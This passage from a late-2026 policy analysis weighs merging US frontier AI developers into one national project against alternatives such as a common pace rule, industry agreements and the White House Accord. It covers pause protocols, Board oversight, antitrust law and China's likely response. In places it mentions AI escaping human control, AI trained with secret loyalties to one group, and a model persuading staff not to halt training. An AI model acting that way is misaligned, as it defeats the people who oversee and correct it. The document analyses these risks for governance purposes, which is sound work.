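China had not merged its developers by late 2026, although it was behind. Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) and Alibaba had all released models that challenged American ones, according to The Korea Times. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September. Caixin Global's *China's AI titans escalate battle for control of digital gateways* (2025) describes ByteDance and Alibaba competing fiercely for users, hardware and staff. DeepSeek and Z.ai were expanding separately to pursue AGI, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US*. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) counts several organisations near the frontier in each country.

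The Chinese state does pool some of what these companies need. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) describes a national network for sharing computing power between public and private data centres, and an $8.2 billion fund for AI start-ups. The report credits private companies with most of the progress and criticises the state for allocating chips inefficiently. Xi Jinping has praised China's ability to concentrate resources on major undertakings, according to enikos.gr's *Σι Τζινπίνγκ*, which cites The New York Times. At the technology park outside Beijing where he said this, the city gives companies free computing power worth tens of millions of dollars. This resembles pooling compute while keeping the companies separate.

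The Jamestown Foundation (2025) describes a more centrally directed effort, a "new national system" in which state bodies, leading laboratories and companies work together towards AGI, with targets for 2027, 2030 and 2035. But companies can share targets without merging into one developer, and these companies kept competing after the government set the targets.

China's leaders issued guidelines in October 2026 that call for technological self-reliance and measures against speculative or duplicative investment, according to VOA's *US and China take different paths on super intelligence regulation*. Officials could cite duplication to justify merging developers or to stop investors from funding dozens of similar start-ups. The guidelines leave the details to government agencies, so they do not settle whether China would merge its developers.

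Chinese leaders also show little sign of slowing down. Xi said in July 2026 that AI must always remain under human control, but also objected to countries that put their own security above that of others, apparently referring to American limits on chip exports. Mint reports that some engineers at leading Chinese labs consider an existential threat remote, partly because they believe they are months or more behind the Americans. RAND adds that Beijing talks less than Washington about a race to AGI and more about using AI in industry.

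China has two plausible reasons for keeping its developers separate. Its leaders may think that competition produces better models, in which case an American merger might not change their minds. Or they may not yet regard AGI as decisive enough to justify a merger. An American national project could persuade them otherwise, and they could then merge their developers quickly because the state already has great power over companies and their investors. Neither explanation has been tested, because the United States has not merged its own developers.

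In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario from April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, China merges its developers first, in mid-2026, because it is behind and short of chips. It then steals the leading American company's model. In one of the two endings, the US president later transfers most of the other American companies' compute to that company. The scenario illustrates how a follower's merger could lead to an American one, but it is not evidence that either will happen, and the Chinese merger did not take place in mid-2026.

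China's response to American export controls may be a better guide to how it would respond to an American merger. China has tried to build its own supply of chips and has given its companies more state support without combining them. If it did the same after a merger, the supply of chips would limit how much Chinese companies could speed up. Over the first year or two, theft and distillation might therefore reduce the American lead more than a Chinese merger would.

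## Whether a merged project would use its freedom to slow down

A merged project could delay a training run without losing customers to a domestic rival, and a lead over the other bloc would give it some months to spare, but its leaders would still have to choose to wait. The single developer in Gan's model slows down so much partly because Gan assumes it is very patient, and a real project might not be. Its behaviour would depend on its orders, who can stop the work, what its leaders get promoted for and who sees its estimates of the danger.

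### Orders and rewards

The government's orders to a project determine what counts as failure. A project told to reach AGI first would fail if a pause let China overtake it, whereas one told to build AGI only when that is safe would fail if it went ahead too early.

American policy in late 2026 is closer to the first kind of order. The Super Intelligence Force's stated aim is to ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Its head, Jay Clayton, wants companies to keep the government informed of risks while "not holding people back", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). A merged project set up by the same government would probably have a similar aim.

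Hadshar and Davidson warn in Forethought's analysis that a merged project could be politically harder to pause at the crucial time, even with a longer lead, because it would exist partly to beat China. The Manhattan Project began largely out of fear of a German bomb, yet it continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945 and tested its first bomb that July. The war with Japan was another reason to continue, so the case shows only that a project can continue for a new purpose when its first one disappears.

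Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, adds that several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed the project's lack of caution largely on inaccurate estimates of German and Soviet progress. It had accepted a small risk that its first test would ignite the atmosphere.

Leaders could also choose to continue for the sake of their own careers. Suppose a training run carries a 5 per cent risk of a serious accident. A director who goes ahead will appear to have been right 19 times out of 20, while a director who stops has to explain a delay whose benefit nobody can see. Hastings-Woodhouse expects the organisation's incentives to favour people with less cautious risk estimates unless strong safeguards prevent it, but none of her proposed safeguards covers leaders' pay or promotion. Under Harris and Harris's plan, a pause would also delay private investors'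 returns, which would be another reason to continue.

### How safety could become easier

If given the right orders, a merged project could set one danger level at which every team would stop. Today each company sets its own, and Anthropic and OpenAI both leave themselves room to relax some of their rules if a rival is less careful. Hastings-Woodhouse considers a single level a key advantage of merging, because no domestic company could then get ahead by using weaker safeguards.

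Information about accidents could also spread faster in a merged project. During testing between May and August 2026, Anthropic's AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website. In October, Clayton's Force was still working out how companies should report such incidents, according to MeriTalk. Companies have commercial and legal reasons to keep their mistakes quiet. In a merged project, the team that found the cause could tell the others the same day, and nobody would lose sales by admitting the fault.

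*A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) made shared safety methods a main aim. Under its plan, the government would require the leading companies to do safety research together and to carry out their riskiest training in secure data centres with no connection to outside networks. It would also pay for research that companies have little commercial reason to do, such as training models that are less efficient but easier to understand. When OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain what each of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons did, it found good explanations for only about 1,000.

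The companies would stay separate for lower-risk work, so this plan is only a partial merger. It would also speed up development in one respect, because the government would build models far more powerful than companies could afford, to study their dangers early.

A merged project would also be easier to oversee. Oversight can take many people, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has nearly 3,000 employees to oversee 54 power plants. People who understand both AI and auditing are rare, and a merger would let them concentrate on one organisation. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks a board for a single AI project could directly judge the project's most dangerous decisions. But if the board or the common standard is wrong, every frontier model in the bloc has the same weakness.

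### Seven proposed safety features

Hastings-Woodhouse assumes that the US government has already merged frontier development, and takes no position on whether it should. She proposes seven safety features, drawing on semi-structured interviews (prepared topics with flexible follow-up questions) with experts in AI safety and governance. She doesn't say how many people she interviewed, who they were, what she asked or which recommendations came from them. The features therefore rest on her own arguments and on examples from other industries, and the interviews are not evidence that experts agree.

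| Feature | How it would work | What it needs from politicians |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Technical teams report dangers quickly to the project's leaders and can formally object to decisions | A law to give whistleblowers more protection |
| Pause protocols | Fixed danger levels trigger a halt, and both junior staff and the president can order one | Acceptance of delays |
| Board oversight | Civilian technical experts approve or reject the most dangerous steps | A law that makes the Board's decisions binding |
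| Audit and risk monitoring | One team checks the project's safety practices and another estimates the probability of catastrophe | Support for a specialised inspector general, if the project has one |
| Geopolitics division | Analysts who do not build AI track rivals' progress and plan for crises | Willingness to negotiate with rivals |
| Verification project | A national laboratory develops ways to check whether countries are obeying limits on AI | Money, and foreign governments willing to accept checks |
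| Automated research plan | The Board limits the authority of AI systems that do AI research and how far they may speed it up | Acceptance of slower progress |

Technical teams would report at regular intervals, after each set increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods), and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous capability. The threshold for a report would be well below the threshold for a halt, so that leaders have time to prepare. For urgent warnings, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a US government system for messages about threats to national security. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time that critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

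A pause could start at the bottom of the organisation:

1. A member of the technical staff sees a possible extreme danger and asks a designated colleague to stop the training run. This colleague has had no contact with the model, so the model cannot have talked them out of it.
2. Within an hour, the staff member explains the halt to the audit and risk teams.
3. If the threat is credible, the Board and a senior official hear of it within several more hours.
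4. If nobody has resolved the problem by then, the Board decides whether to resume training.

Such a rule makes false alarms and even sabotage more likely, as Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges. False alarms could still waste little time. If 1,000 staff each ordered one unnecessary halt every 1,000 months, the project would have about one a month. If senior staff cleared each halt within an hour, the project would lose about 0.14 per cent of its training time, plus whatever time it took to restart. Toyota gives its factory workers a similar power to stop the production line.

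The project would also have to stop at planned checkpoints before and after pre-training, before using a model internally, and before giving it access to more systems or data. At each one, the technical team would present a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that the next step is safe. The project could continue only if a supermajority of the Board agreed.

The project's managers could introduce the reporting rules, the channel for objections and the risk team on their own. A binding Board would need Congress to act, and the verification project is of limited use unless a rival government also wants an agreement. The pause rules would take the most political will. Hastings-Woodhouse believes that nobody can yet write a complete safety case for models much more capable than today's, and concludes that following her protocols would delay AGI until researchers make scientific breakthroughs.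 A government that adopted all seven features would in effect be agreeing to that delay in advance, so one that wanted to win a race would have good reason to leave out the binding ones.

### Whether the Board could refuse

Hastings-Woodhouse does not specify the size of the supermajority. To see how the size would matter, suppose the Board has five members, each with an independent 30 per cent chance of misjudging a model, whether the model is dangerous or safe.

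| Votes needed to continue | Dangerous models approved | Safe models held back | Dangerous models approved if two members always vote yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 16% | 16% | 66% |
| Four | 3% | 47% | 22% |

Requiring four votes makes the Board much safer but also blocks almost half of the safe models, so the project would move slowly even when it didn't need to. Much of the protection disappears if the president fills two seats with people who always vote yes. The protection would also shrink if all the members relied on the same misleading tests.

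A recent court decision makes independence harder to guarantee. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled in Trump v. Slaughter that Congress may not limit the president to removing Federal Trade Commission members "for cause", such as misconduct. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the ruling overturned a precedent from 1935. Presidents can now dismiss the heads of most independent agencies at will, according to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026). The Federal Reserve is an exception, but an AI Board would probably not be. The president could then remove board members who voted against a training run, although replacing them would take time if the Senate had to confirm their successors.

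A president can also weaken a board by leaving its seats empty. Hastings-Woodhouse partly models her Board on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, five experts who oversee safety at US nuclear weapons sites. That board has not had all five members since before the Covid-19 pandemic, according to the DNFSB Office of the Inspector General (2025). It needs three members to make formal decisions, but it fell to two when its chair retired in January 2025 and to one by late October.

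GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) warned that the board's one remaining member would have limited authority. After a year without enough members, the board could give the Energy Department "only nonbinding advice", according to a GAO report quoted in The Spokesman-Review. The board had never been able to force the department to accept its recommendations, but the department had to respond to them. Shetty (2025) reports in *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* that the board continued its safety evaluations, including work on a plutonium facility at Los Alamos.

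An AI Board with the power that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes would be harder to weaken in this way, because the project would need its approval at every checkpoint and empty seats would stop the work. A president in a hurry would have a reason to fill the seats, but also to choose compliant members or ask Congress to change the rule.

### Secrecy and outside critics

A board can judge a project only on the information it receives. Under Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, the Board, selected officials, the auditors and the risk team would receive reports on dangerous capabilities. If the project fell under the Defense Department's inspector general, Congress would also receive reports on the inspector's findings twice a year. The public would see those reports within 60 days, but without material that could threaten national security. In an AI project, the withheld material could include most of the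 evidence about its most capable models.

An agency can restrict its own overseer. The Energy Department once issued an order that sharply limited the nuclear weapons board's access to the department's contractors. Defense Daily's *Federal Safety Board Details Fears of Lost Access at Nuclear Weapons Sites* describes how officials said they would preserve that access but did not convince the board. A merged AI project under pressure to finish would have a similar reason to keep bad news from its Board.

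Separate companies are not very open either. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies that signed the White House accord have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and aim to have independent board committees review compliance by 31 January 2027. The promises are voluntary, and the companies choose the auditors. But a company's rivals can also test the models it releases. Hadshar and Davidson point out that rivals have the skill and incentive to expose the company's faults, and may publish safety research to look more responsible. A merged project would lose these critics and any outside researchers who could no longer use its models.

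The government could give independent experts security clearances. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests recruiting Board members from independent research organisations such as METR and Redwood Research. This would bring outside knowledge into the project, but these experts could then not discuss secret findings in public. The project could also keep some safety work outside its strictest security. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes this for the verification project, because methods for checking an international agreement are less sensitive than the models themselves and work better if other countries help develop them.

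### Competition inside the project

Teams in a merged project could still race each other, as Hadshar and Davidson warn. They might compete for chips and the chance to build the next model, even though they would no longer compete for customers. If one team paused and the project gave that team's chips to another, every team leader would learn to avoid pausing. The project could reduce this pressure by letting a paused team keep its chips for safety work. Project leaders could also extend any pause to every team working on the same kind of model.

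States in an allied project would have competing interests too. Forethought's Intelsat plan gives members profits in proportion to their investment, so a long pause would cost them money. The plan also lists threats other countries could use to make the United States share control. They could threaten to withhold chip-making machines, supply China instead, or build their own rival project, as European countries did when they created Airbus to compete with Boeing. They could make the same threats later in a dispute over whether to slow down.

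The voting rules in Forethought's plan make it easier to block a model's release than to stop its training. Deployment counts as a major decision, and any four of the nine founders could block it. But the draft treaty does not count starting or pausing a training run as a major decision, so the United States could do either alone unless the project's responsible scaling policy said otherwise. Members would adopt that policy by a two-thirds vote, so the other countries' best chance to secure a right to pause would be before training began.

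A founder could also use its kill switch to stop the work without winning a vote. Forethought's plan expresses doubt that the United States would accept this and offers a milder alternative, in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. Destroying them could slow the project, but the United States could continue with the remaining chips.

### Concentration of power

Hadshar and Davidson's main objection to a merger is about who would control the project's AI, and it applies whether or not the project slowed down. A single project would have more resources than any of today's companies and no domestic rival with similar technology. It would also work more closely with the government, because the president and other officials can give more attention to one project than to several. The government and the project would then be less able to check each other.

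At worst, a small group could use the AI to seize power. Hadshar and Davidson worry especially about secret loyalties, where someone trains an AI to serve one person or group while it appears to serve everyone. Fewer outsiders would have the skill to discover this if all the leading experts worked for one project. The project could also more easily keep its best systems for itself, because it would not need to sell them to compete.

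Everyone else would probably have weaker access to advanced AI for the same reason. Competing companies gain by offering better services to more people at lower prices, but a single project would have much less incentive to do so. Future AI may help people run businesses, do research or influence politics, so weaker access would inconvenience them and reduce their power.

The government could limit the project's authority in response. Hadshar and Davidson suggest making the project disclose its capabilities and risk analyses widely, and forbidding it to lobby politicians, invest in media companies or pay for advertising. Their design in which private companies adapt and sell the project's models would also give everyone else better access. Hastings-Woodhouse puts concentration of power outside her paper's scope, but would limit the Board to technical safety questions so that it does not also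 decide how the country uses AI against its rivals. She concedes that the two kinds of decision cannot always be separated, because fear of a rival can influence how much danger the Board accepts.

Another reply is to share control among several states. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers the possibility that very rapid progress would give the first AGI project enough power to become, in practice, a world government. If so, several democracies would be safer in charge than one, because the others could oppose a member that became authoritarian. They should also agree to renegotiate the arrangement later, since nobody knows how best to govern such a project. The Intelsat plan would require renegotiation within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. It would also encrypt each model and divide it among the founders, making it harder for one country to take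 the model for itself.

Hadshar and Davidson accept that such checks could help but consider them easier to reverse than competition. A rule that makes the project disclose its risks lasts only as long as politicians enforce it, and a powerful project could ignore it or persuade them to drop it. A company facing competitors has to keep offering good services to survive, even if nobody orders it to. Shared control is harder for one government to reverse, but it also depends on states still obeying the treaty after one of them has become much stronger.

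Competition could also end if a company's AI rapidly improved itself, because that company might pull so far ahead that its rivals could no longer check it. Hadshar and Davidson take this danger seriously, but think governments could prevent it by, for example, requiring the leader to sell access to models nearly as good as its best. That also depends on politicians enforcing a rule, so keeping companies separate does not remove the problem, though it leaves experts and resources outside the leading company if the rule fails.

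Their judgement against merging also depends on their estimate of the other risks. They put the probability of catastrophe from AI that escapes human control below 10 per cent, and expect regulation to reduce the worst racing between separate companies. Someone who thinks that catastrophe much more likely, or regulation much less likely to work, could accept more concentrated power in exchange for a project that is able to stop. That exchange makes sense only if the project's leaders would use their ability to stop, and if others could still check their power.

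## Coordinating developers without merging them

A merger is worth its dangers only if it works better than the best arrangement that keeps the companies separate. Like a merger, some of these arrangements weaken the two forces that speed up rivals in Gan's model, the contest for the prize and the hazard externality, but they leave each company with the compute it already has.

### A common rule on pace

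A common rule, such as a legal limit on every developer's research share, removes both forces among the companies it binds. If the government tightens the limit, no company falls behind a rival, and the government can consider the danger from all the developers.

Restraint by one company reduces the risk of catastrophe much less. Gan holds one of three developers at a low research share and lets the other two choose their best response. Without any restraint, all three would choose a research share of 50 per cent, and the probability of catastrophe would be 75 per cent.

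| Restrained developer's research share | Rivals' research share | Catastrophe probability, one restrained | Catastrophe probability, rule for all three | Part of the rule's benefit that one achieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

Even a company that almost stops its research achieves only 27 per cent of the risk reduction, because its rivals slow down only part of the way. A slight slowdown may not slow them at all. In Gan's model, rivals slow down in response only if the prize is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times as much as one company, where *N* is the number of developers. With three developers, the threshold is three times the value of one company, which is exactly the prize Gan assumes, so a slight slowdown has no effect on the others. With four developers, the threshold is eight times, and rivals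 competing for a smaller prize would speed up if they had the chips.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful that one company's restraint can influence others. In their model, competitors should slow down if a company convincingly commits to safer, slower development, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. Gan's results are similar when the restraint is large, but they suggest that most of the danger would remain.

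A common rule also has an advantage over a merger. Separate companies under a common rule slow down with any cut to their research share, whereas three merged developers with pooled chips slow down only if they cut theirs to less than a third of its former level.

Competition from the other bloc limits how much a domestic rule can slow American companies. In the earlier example, Chinese developers start six months late and finish in month 24. If the American companies insist on finishing first, they can stretch their takeoff from 18 months to just under 24, which gives a research share of about 19 per cent under Gan's equation. Interpolating between Gan's results gives a catastrophe probability of roughly 61 per cent, far above the 6 per cent under a rule with no deadline. This estimate is new and leaves out the danger from the Chinese projects. A merged American project would face the same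 deadline and would be no safer in this model, where pooled chips do not speed up safety learning.

### Catching a company that cheats

A company could gain a lot by breaking the rule secretly. Suppose the limit is 7.7 per cent, which gives a takeoff of 30 months. A developer that used 50 per cent throughout would finish in 18 months, and its chance of winning the prize would rise from 33 to 55 per cent. Gan's equation can also show how quickly inspectors would have to notice, if the research share may change during the takeoff:

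- A company that cheats for the first three months and then returns to the limit finishes less than one month early.
- A company that starts cheating in month 24 finishes in month 26.6, or 3.4 months early. Inspectors who needed three months to notice would be too late.

Inspections therefore have to become faster as models become more capable. Inspectors would also need to see what each company does with its chips. This is harder than counting them because a company could record experiments as customer service or ordinary internal use. A limit on the size of individual training runs would be easier to check. But final training runs made up only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, so it would leave most research untouched.

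Congress has considered some of the necessary powers. The FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Companies that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties, and the government would license independent organisations to assess developers. This emergency power would apply to one dangerous company at a time and would not limit the pace of the others.

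In November, Trahan was rewriting the bill to add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte, her Republican co-author, had not yet agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats won majorities in both houses that month, which may help stricter bills from January. But President Trump has dismissed the companies' calls for a slower pace, and neither majority is large enough to override a veto without Republican votes.

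### Publishing every finding at once

In Gan's model, developers would also slow to the pace a common rule would set if each immediately published everything it learned about making models more capable. A developer that did more research would then speed up its rivals as much as itself, so it could not get ahead.

Publication also removes the hazard externality. With three developers, extra research by one moves the shared frontier a third as far as it would move if all three did the same. The time saved and the danger added are both a third as large, so the developer weighs them in the same proportion as the whole industry would. The average research share falls to 0.06 per cent, compared with 0.33 per cent if only the contest for the prize disappears.

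In practice, publication would fall short of this. A company that released its findings six months late could keep a six-month head start. Using Gan's value for the reward for being early, that head start would raise its chance of beating two otherwise equal rivals from 33 to 44 per cent. Companies could also keep some research private, and each secret would give them a reason to speed up again.

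Foreign rivals are a bigger obstacle. Chinese developers could read whatever American companies published, which would remove much of the American lead and the time it gives companies to work on safety. If American companies shared findings only with each other, they would have to keep them from China, and they already struggle to protect their own secrets. Gan's model does not include foreign readers.

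The result also depends on Gan's choice to average the companies' research, which means that three companies that share everything advance no faster than one of them would alone. In practice, sharing would save them from repeating each other's experiments. Companies with no reason to race could respond by doing less research, but if they kept racing because findings were published late or only in part, the shared findings could speed up the race.

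### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the main arrangement that American companies have actually accepted. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists four layers of checks:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. They should also stop models from hacking other systems.
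- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An outside auditor or evaluator checks them independently.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. But the accord has no penalties and does not name a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. One company could therefore satisfy it with much easier tests than another.

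The accord doesn't limit research shares, training compute or release dates, so each company gains as much from speeding up as before. Gan finds that even if the accord's audits led every company to spend 25 per cent of its compute on safety, the risk of catastrophe would still be 54 per cent, compared with 4 per cent if a common rule also limited their pace. Making the four layers compulsory would not close that gap. The audits could still help with a later rule, because inspectors who already knew a company's systems would be better able to check its pace.

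On 3 December, administration officials met the companies and agreed on deadlines. By the end of the month, each company is to form its internal team and announce how it will introduce the controls, according to Reuters. Minimum internal standards should be in place by 31 January 2027. The Super Intelligence Force is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI at about the same time, 120 days after its creation, according to Crowell & Moring. None of these deadlines concerns the speed of development.

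### An agreement among the companies

The second step of Amodei's plan addresses speed through limits that companies would agree on among themselves. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes capability checkpoints as one form these limits could take. For example, if a model reached a certain success rate at breaking into software by itself, its developer would have to pass agreed safety tests before developing it further or releasing it. Companies could also limit training compute, the structure of training runs or the use of AI to improve AI.

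If companies kept to an agreement, it would have much the same effect as a common rule, but only on those that joined. Its details could also favour some members over others. A checkpoint whose safety tests take every company equally long leaves their order unchanged. But if the first company to reach it has to work out how to pass and the others can copy its method, the leader loses part of its lead and has less reason to sign.

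A few days after Amodei published his plan, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said OpenAI had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. The talks seem to have been about safety measures, not a general slowdown, as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* notes.

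Lehane saw no need for an antitrust waiver for such talks. But by 7 October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. At least some of the companies evidently thought current law was an obstacle.

### What competition law allows

American law lets each company slow down by itself and lets companies share some information about dangers. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes this as a useful model for sharing incident reports, weaknesses in models and defensive methods. Joint testing can also be lawful, depending on the details. Agreements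 about release dates, training investment or the pace of development are much riskier legally.

The Sherman Act forbids competitors to restrain trade unreasonably. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but they condemn some agreements without considering the benefits, including plain agreements to limit output. Holland & Knight warn that a court might treat an agreed slowdown this way, and then the safety reasons for it would probably not save it. Companies would be safer legally if they funded safety research together and set their timetables separately, but that would not slow the race.

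The National Cooperative Research and Production Act makes courts weigh the benefits of qualifying research ventures and standard-setting, though Holland & Knight consider its protection only partial. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) wants lawmakers to consider new protections modelled on such laws, because fear of prosecution can stop companies from cooperating even where the law allows it. The cooperation he considers useful includes an agreed pause when models cross a danger threshold, and shared compute for safety work. Using the shared chips only for safety would give companies one benefit of pooling without giving anyone more compute to race with.

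Officials have shown little enthusiasm for an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption together, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He thinks such companies want to keep out challengers. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, made a similar complaint.

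Companies that set a common safety threshold can influence when a competitor's model reaches the market, as *The “Safety” Cartel* argues. A public rule could reduce this danger by applying only to the largest developers. The FRONTIER Act similarly bases its audit requirements on a company's revenue and resources.

Companies also lack up-to-date guidance. In December 2024, the government withdrew its general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. It asked for comments on a replacement in early 2026 but had not issued one by July, according to *The “Safety” Cartel*. In September, the Justice Department was reportedly considering guidance on AI safety, and the head of its antitrust division, Stanley Woodward, invited AI companies to bring their concerns to him. On 17 November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) still treated the legality of an agreed slowdown as an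 open question.

Guidance would not fully protect the companies, because private plaintiffs can sue regardless of what regulators think. Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini did so on 18 September. They claim that the companies made an illegal deal when their leaders publicly agreed with Amodei (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). They accept that each company may slow down on its own and object only to a joint decision (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Public support for an essay is weak evidence of a binding deal, but the case shows that even talking about a slowdown carries legal risk.

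The most advanced proposal for an antitrust exemption, from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff, would let AI companies share information about cyber and biological threats, loss of control over AI, and Chinese attempts to steal from them. It would not cover agreements on the pace of AI development. Senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. At the start of December, lawmakers were still proposing changes to the final bill.

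Companies that want to slow down together therefore need either a wider antitrust exemption or a law that limits how fast they can go. The law would be simpler, because a company that obeys a public limit has not made an agreement with its competitors.

### One training project and several sellers

Hadshar and Davidson's design would give pre-training and safety tests to one project and leave more than five companies to adapt its models and sell them. The law would forbid the project from selling AI services, so it could not charge customers monopoly prices or spend the profits on lobbying. The design would pool less compute than a full merger because the companies could keep the chips they use to serve customers. Such chips made up about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025.

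A joint pre-training project ends domestic racing only if pre-training sets the pace of AI progress. Much of the progress in 2026 came from reinforcement learning, which companies usually do after pre-training. If companies could make models much more capable at that stage, the race would move there, and the government would have to limit their work as well. The project could also build AI agents to speed up its own research. It might then advance as quickly as a fully merged project, and China would have similar reasons to respond.

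### A cautious public developer

A government could instead add a safety-first developer, without taking over any company or restricting its research. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, this kind of developer makes private companies more cautious. Switzerland is pursuing a similar idea, according to UChicago News.

But companies would respond only if they believed the project would stay cautious. An American government that wants to lead the world in superintelligence would find it hard to promise caution, and a later president could order the project to hurry. The project would also need frontier-level chips and staff. It would draw some of these away from private companies, but it would also create another advanced model that could fail or that a foreign state could steal. Gan's figures for one restrained developer suggest that most of the race would continue even if the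 project kept its promise.

### The options compared

No government has tried most of these arrangements at the frontier, so the rival bloc's responses in the table are judgements. A full merger appears first for comparison.

| Option | Rivalry removed | Compute pooled | Likely response of the rival bloc | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full merger | All of it inside the bloc | All of the companies' compute | Alarm, theft and perhaps its own merger | Faster development if the project does not choose to wait |
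| Common rule on pace | The gain from speeding up, for every company bound | None | Keeps its pace and catches up, unless it accepts a similar rule | Inspectors must detect cheating quickly |
| One company's restraint | Very little | None | Little change | Rivals slow down only partly |
| Immediate publication of all findings | All of it in theory | None, but companies share knowledge | Uses the findings to catch up | Delays and secrets restart the race |
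| White House Accord | None | None | Little change | No limit on speed and no penalties |
| Industry agreement on pace | The gain from speeding up, among members that comply | None | Keeps its pace and catches up | Legal risk and weak enforcement |
| One training project, several sellers | Competition in pre-training | Mostly compute for pre-training | Similar to a full merger | The race may move to later stages of training |
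| Cautious public developer | Some pressure on private companies | None from the companies | Little change, unless it suspects a military purpose | Companies may doubt that it will stay cautious |
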